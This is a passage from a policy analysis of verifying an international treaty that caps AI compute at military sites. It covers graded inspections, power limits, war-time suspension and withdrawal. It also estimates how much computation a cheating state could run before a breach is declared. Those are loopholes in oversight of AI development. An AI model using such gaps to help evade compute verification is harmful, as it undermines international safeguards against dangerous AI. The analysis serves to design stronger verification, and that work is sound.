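2. Within 20 days, a spare summing device repeats the calculation, and the host state hands over any chips that the verifier has selected for testing.
3. Within 40 days, a small team that both sides have approved enters under escort. It examines the summing device and a random selection of racks, with screens covered and no access to models or data.
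4. If the host state refuses or the team cannot resolve the matter, the agreement treats the site as in breach.

If the first step resolves nine out of ten innocent failures and the second resolves nine out of ten of the rest, an honest country would have less than a 2% chance of having to admit a team in a given year. That estimate would not hold if all the summing devices shared a flaw, because 20 sites might then fail together.

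Under the third step, an enclave stays excluded only while its reports are in order. Many officers would object, but without this step the only option left would be an accusation. They might accept it more readily if the parties had rehearsed the visit and agreed on what the team could see.

Graded steps do give a cheater time. If Enclave 07 ran at full speed from 1 January, failed to report on 10 April and then used the full 40 days, it could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before anyone declared a breach. Frequent excuses would give it even more time, so a second missing report within, say, two years should go straight to the second step.

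A temporary power limit could remove much of the advantage. While a report was overdue, the site would have to keep its demand below 1 MW, which could be checked with a sealed meter at the fence, on the site's dedicated supply line. That is enough power for about 1,000 H100s, which could not exceed the quarterly cap in 16-bit arithmetic, so the investigation would not have to be rushed. The limit would fail if the base had a hidden generator, and it would be too loose for more efficient chips. The military would also lose seven-eighths of the site's computing whenever a meter broke, which would give it a strong incentive to keep spares.

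The choice matters more because of the possible punishments. Under the MIRI draft, the response to a confirmed violation could include sanctions, extra monitoring or the surrender of chips. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or even bomb the other country's AI hardware. A missing report alone should never count as credible evidence of such an attempt.

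### War and withdrawal

The MIRI draft has no provision for suspending verification during a war, and a military would almost certainly demand such a provision. An agreement could let a host state stop sending reports for 90 days at a time, with notice to the other parties, while the meters kept counting. The state would have to release the missing reports after the war. Until then, the verifier would have no warning of a surge in compute. Running at full speed for a year, Enclave 07 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times its quarterly cap.

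The agreement would also have to define war. A broad definition would let a state suspend reports over a border skirmish, while a narrow one might force it to reveal its computing during the crisis before the fighting. A rival could also infer from sudden notice of a suspension that an attack was coming. A state could invoke the clause most safely once everyone knew that the war had begun, but that is not when its military would most want secrecy.

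Withdrawing from the treaty is the most straightforward way for a country to end reporting, and perhaps the most dangerous. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing country would have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. The commentary says this would be difficult to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions.

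The chips in an excluded enclave would be on the departing state's bases, behind its own guards. The commentary mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, or hardware placed in a third country. Few militaries would accept either for a site they had refused to open to inspectors. More realistically, the notice period would give the other parties time to prepare, and Enclave 07's continued reports would be some evidence that the host state had not started early. If the reports stopped on the day it gave notice, the others would have to plan for 8,000 chips running at full speed.
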